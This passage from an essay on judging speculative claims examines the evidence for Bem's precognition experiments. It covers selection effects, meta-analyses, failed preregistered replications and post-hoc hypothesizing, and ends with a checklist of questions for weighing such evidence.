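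Selection is harder to rule out, though Bem was more open about it than most authors. He wrote that the experiments needed extensive pilot testing, and that researchers try and discard many procedures. He mentioned a small experiment that had found nothing, and several personality measures that did not predict who would do well. The first experiment alone used erotic, negative, neutral and positive pictures. If a researcher would accept a high score on any one of the four kinds, chance would produce at least one significant result almost one time in five. Bem wrote that the erotic pictures were his main hypothesis, but he had not preregistered it, so readers can't check whether he chose it in advance.

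He also cited an earlier analysis of 309 experiments on guessing future targets. The average result was 0.69 standard errors above chance, and the analysts calculated that it would take 46 unreported studies for every reported one to cancel the overall finding. That figure gives far too much reassurance, because the analysts assumed that the unreported studies would average exactly zero. If researchers mainly hide results below chance, the hidden studies will average less than zero. If there were no effect and researchers left every below-chance result unpublished, there would be only one hidden study for each published one, but the published ones would average 0.80 standard errors above chance, which is more than the 0.69 the analysts found. Nobody has shown that selection was that severe.

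### The replications

In *Feeling the Future: A Meta-Analysis of 90 Experiments*, Bem and colleagues (2016) combined studies from 33 laboratories and found an average effect of 0.09 standard deviations. Luck alone would almost never produce a combined result this strong, and seven of their eight checks suggested that selection had not compromised the data. In the independent replications, the effect was 0.06, only about a quarter of what Bem had found in 2011, but it still counted as a success because he had not stated a minimum effect size.

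A smaller effect is also much harder to refute. *Failing the Future* (Ritchie, Wiseman and French, 2012) reports three preregistered, exact repeats of the ninth experiment, on recall, all of which failed. Across the 150 people tested, the combined p-value was .83, so the difference was slightly in the wrong direction. If the true effect were 0.22, a test with 150 people would succeed about 85% of the time, so the failure would divide the odds on the claim by about 6. If the true effect were 0.06, the test would succeed only 18% of the time, and the failure would hardly change the odds.

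Bem and colleagues contrasted the slow recall task with the others, which call for quick judgements. In their analysis, the fast tasks had an average effect of 0.11 and the slow ones 0.03, which was not significant. In 2011, Bem had expected the recall experiments to be among the easiest to replicate, and the second of them had produced his largest effect, 0.42. Bem and colleagues were therefore using the distinction between fast and slow tasks to explain why his own forecast had failed. That would be a respectable amendment if the fast tasks later succeeded in studies that excluded selection.

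*A preregistered multi-lab replication of Maier et al. (2014, Exp. 4)* (2020) tested whether people avoid unpleasant pictures before a computer selects them. The original evidence had been weak, with a Bayes factor of 2 in favour of the effect. The replication tested 2,004 people, and its result was about four times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one. *Examining implicit beliefs in a replication attempt of a time-reversed priming task* (2021) repeated the experiment with matching and clashing words. People tended to respond more slowly before a matching word, the opposite of the prediction. The article nevertheless describes the work as part of a "progressive research program" on how belief affects such experiments. Of at least four hypotheses, one succeeded, which concerned an interaction involving unconscious beliefs. By Lakatos's standard, this is weak support for calling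 the program progressive.

The Transparent Psi Project repeated Bem's first experiment in several laboratories, using a plan that sceptics and supporters, including Bem, had agreed on in advance, and found no effect. Replication Index's *Why the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology Should Retract Article* (2018), in a note added in 2023, quotes the project's conclusion that the earlier positive results probably reflect methodological biases. The post treats this as indirect confirmation that Bem used questionable practices. That goes too far, because a failed replication can show that an earlier result was probably wrong without showing how it came about.

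Counting studies would not have settled the matter. FORRT's online replication record, *Feeling the future*, lists eight replications of Bem's article, of which seven failed and one had a mixed outcome. Someone who relied on that list would reject precognition, but someone who relied on the 90 experiments in the meta-analysis might accept it.

### A prediction that changed direction

Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, ran three online versions of the curtain experiment with 26,483 people. They used the Transparent Psi Project's procedures and also had a random number generator make the guesses, to check for hidden bias.

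The first study tested Bem's prediction that people would be right more than 50% of the time for erotic pictures. In the standard version, they were right 49.48% of the time, so the prediction failed. The researchers then noticed that this was slightly below chance, with a p-value of .042 if they counted a difference in either direction. Perhaps people were using precognition to avoid the pictures.

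Walleczek and colleagues call this practice "post-confirmatory hypothesizing", and they warn that parapsychologists often report such findings after a preregistered test has failed. They decided to report their own such finding only if they also tested it. For the second study, they preregistered a prediction that the score would differ from 50% in either direction. The score was 49.65% (p = .013), so the prediction succeeded. In the third study, the score was 50.07%, and the prediction failed.

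The registered prediction allowed every score except those close to 50%, which is about as vague as a prediction can be. But the researchers also chose their sample sizes using an expected score, which we can treat as a point prediction. For the second study they expected 49.48%, the score from the first. The actual result was about 11 times as probable if that was the true rate as if people were only guessing. For the third study they expected 49.61%, and the actual result was several thousand times as probable if people were only guessing as if that was the true rate. The third study had 217,800 trials with erotic pictures, so it would very likely have detected a real effect of the expected size.

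Walleczek and colleagues conclude that the second study's result was more plausibly a false positive than precognition. If they had stopped after two studies, they would have had much less reason to say so, and readers would have seen a surprising finding confirmed by a large preregistered study.

### The predicted effect of 0.20

*Predicted as observed?*, the 2022 article that proposed the similarity index, applies the index to the meta-analysis. The article assumes the claim predicts an effect of 0.20 and keeps only the 51 peer-reviewed experiments. (It says this excludes 49 of the 90, but the correct number is 39.) The effect was in the wrong direction in 16 experiments and zero in 2. In 22 it was in the right direction but not close enough to 0.20, and in 11 it was close enough. Those 11 were all too small to be convincing, because even if the prediction of 0.20 were correct, only 23%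 to 42% of studies of their sizes would have produced a result close enough to it. The article concludes that the evidence is too weak to accept the predicted effect.

The 16 results in the wrong direction are stronger evidence than this conclusion suggests. If the true effect were 0.20, a study of 100 people would give a negative result about 2% of the time, and a study of 50 people about 8%. Even if all 51 experiments had only 50 people each, we would expect only about four negative results. So the evidence counts against an effect of 0.20, rather than just being too weak to support it.

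The evidence counts less clearly against a much smaller effect. If precognition did not exist and researchers published everything, about half of the experiments should have had negative results, noticeably more than the sixteen that did. Either there is a tiny effect, or some of the negative results are missing. The tally fits both explanations, so the large preregistered studies carry more weight than the other experiments combined.

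The figure of 0.20 is also only weakly connected to the claim, because it comes from Bem's choice of sample size, not from any theory of precognition. If the true effect were 0.05, a defender could say that Bem had never predicted a larger one.

Bem acknowledged that nobody had a theory to explain his results. He argued that scientists have often discovered a phenomenon decades before they could explain it, and he described attempts to base precognition on quantum physics as closer to metaphors than models. Meehl concluded that a theory can be meaningful before anyone can test it, and that psychologists should leave some interesting theories alone until they have the means to test them. His example was the early nineteenth-century philosopher Auguste Comte, who thought it obvious that nobody could ever learn what the stars are made of, because nobody could bring a piece of one into a laboratory.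 Scientists later found out from the stars' light. Precognition is different because anyone with a computer can count correct guesses, but no theory specifies how many there should be.

### A checklist

A reader can put these questions to the evidence for any speculative claim.

1. **Which results would have counted against the claim, and did anyone write them down first?** For Bem's neutral pictures, no result would have.
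2. **How often would the predicted result occur if the claim were false?** Random targets keep this to about 5% in a single honest test. In a survey it could be 50%.
3. **What did the researchers try and leave out?** Look for pilots, extra measures, and groups or pictures that could each have provided a success.
4. **Could the failed studies have detected the effect?** Use the size that supporters claimed at the start, since almost any study can miss a smaller one.
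5. **Did the explanations of failure lead to new predictions, and did those succeed?** The distinction between fast and slow tasks led to one, and it failed.
6. **What happened in the largest studies that excluded selection?** If the effect shrinks towards zero there, a long list of smaller successes should not restore much confidence.
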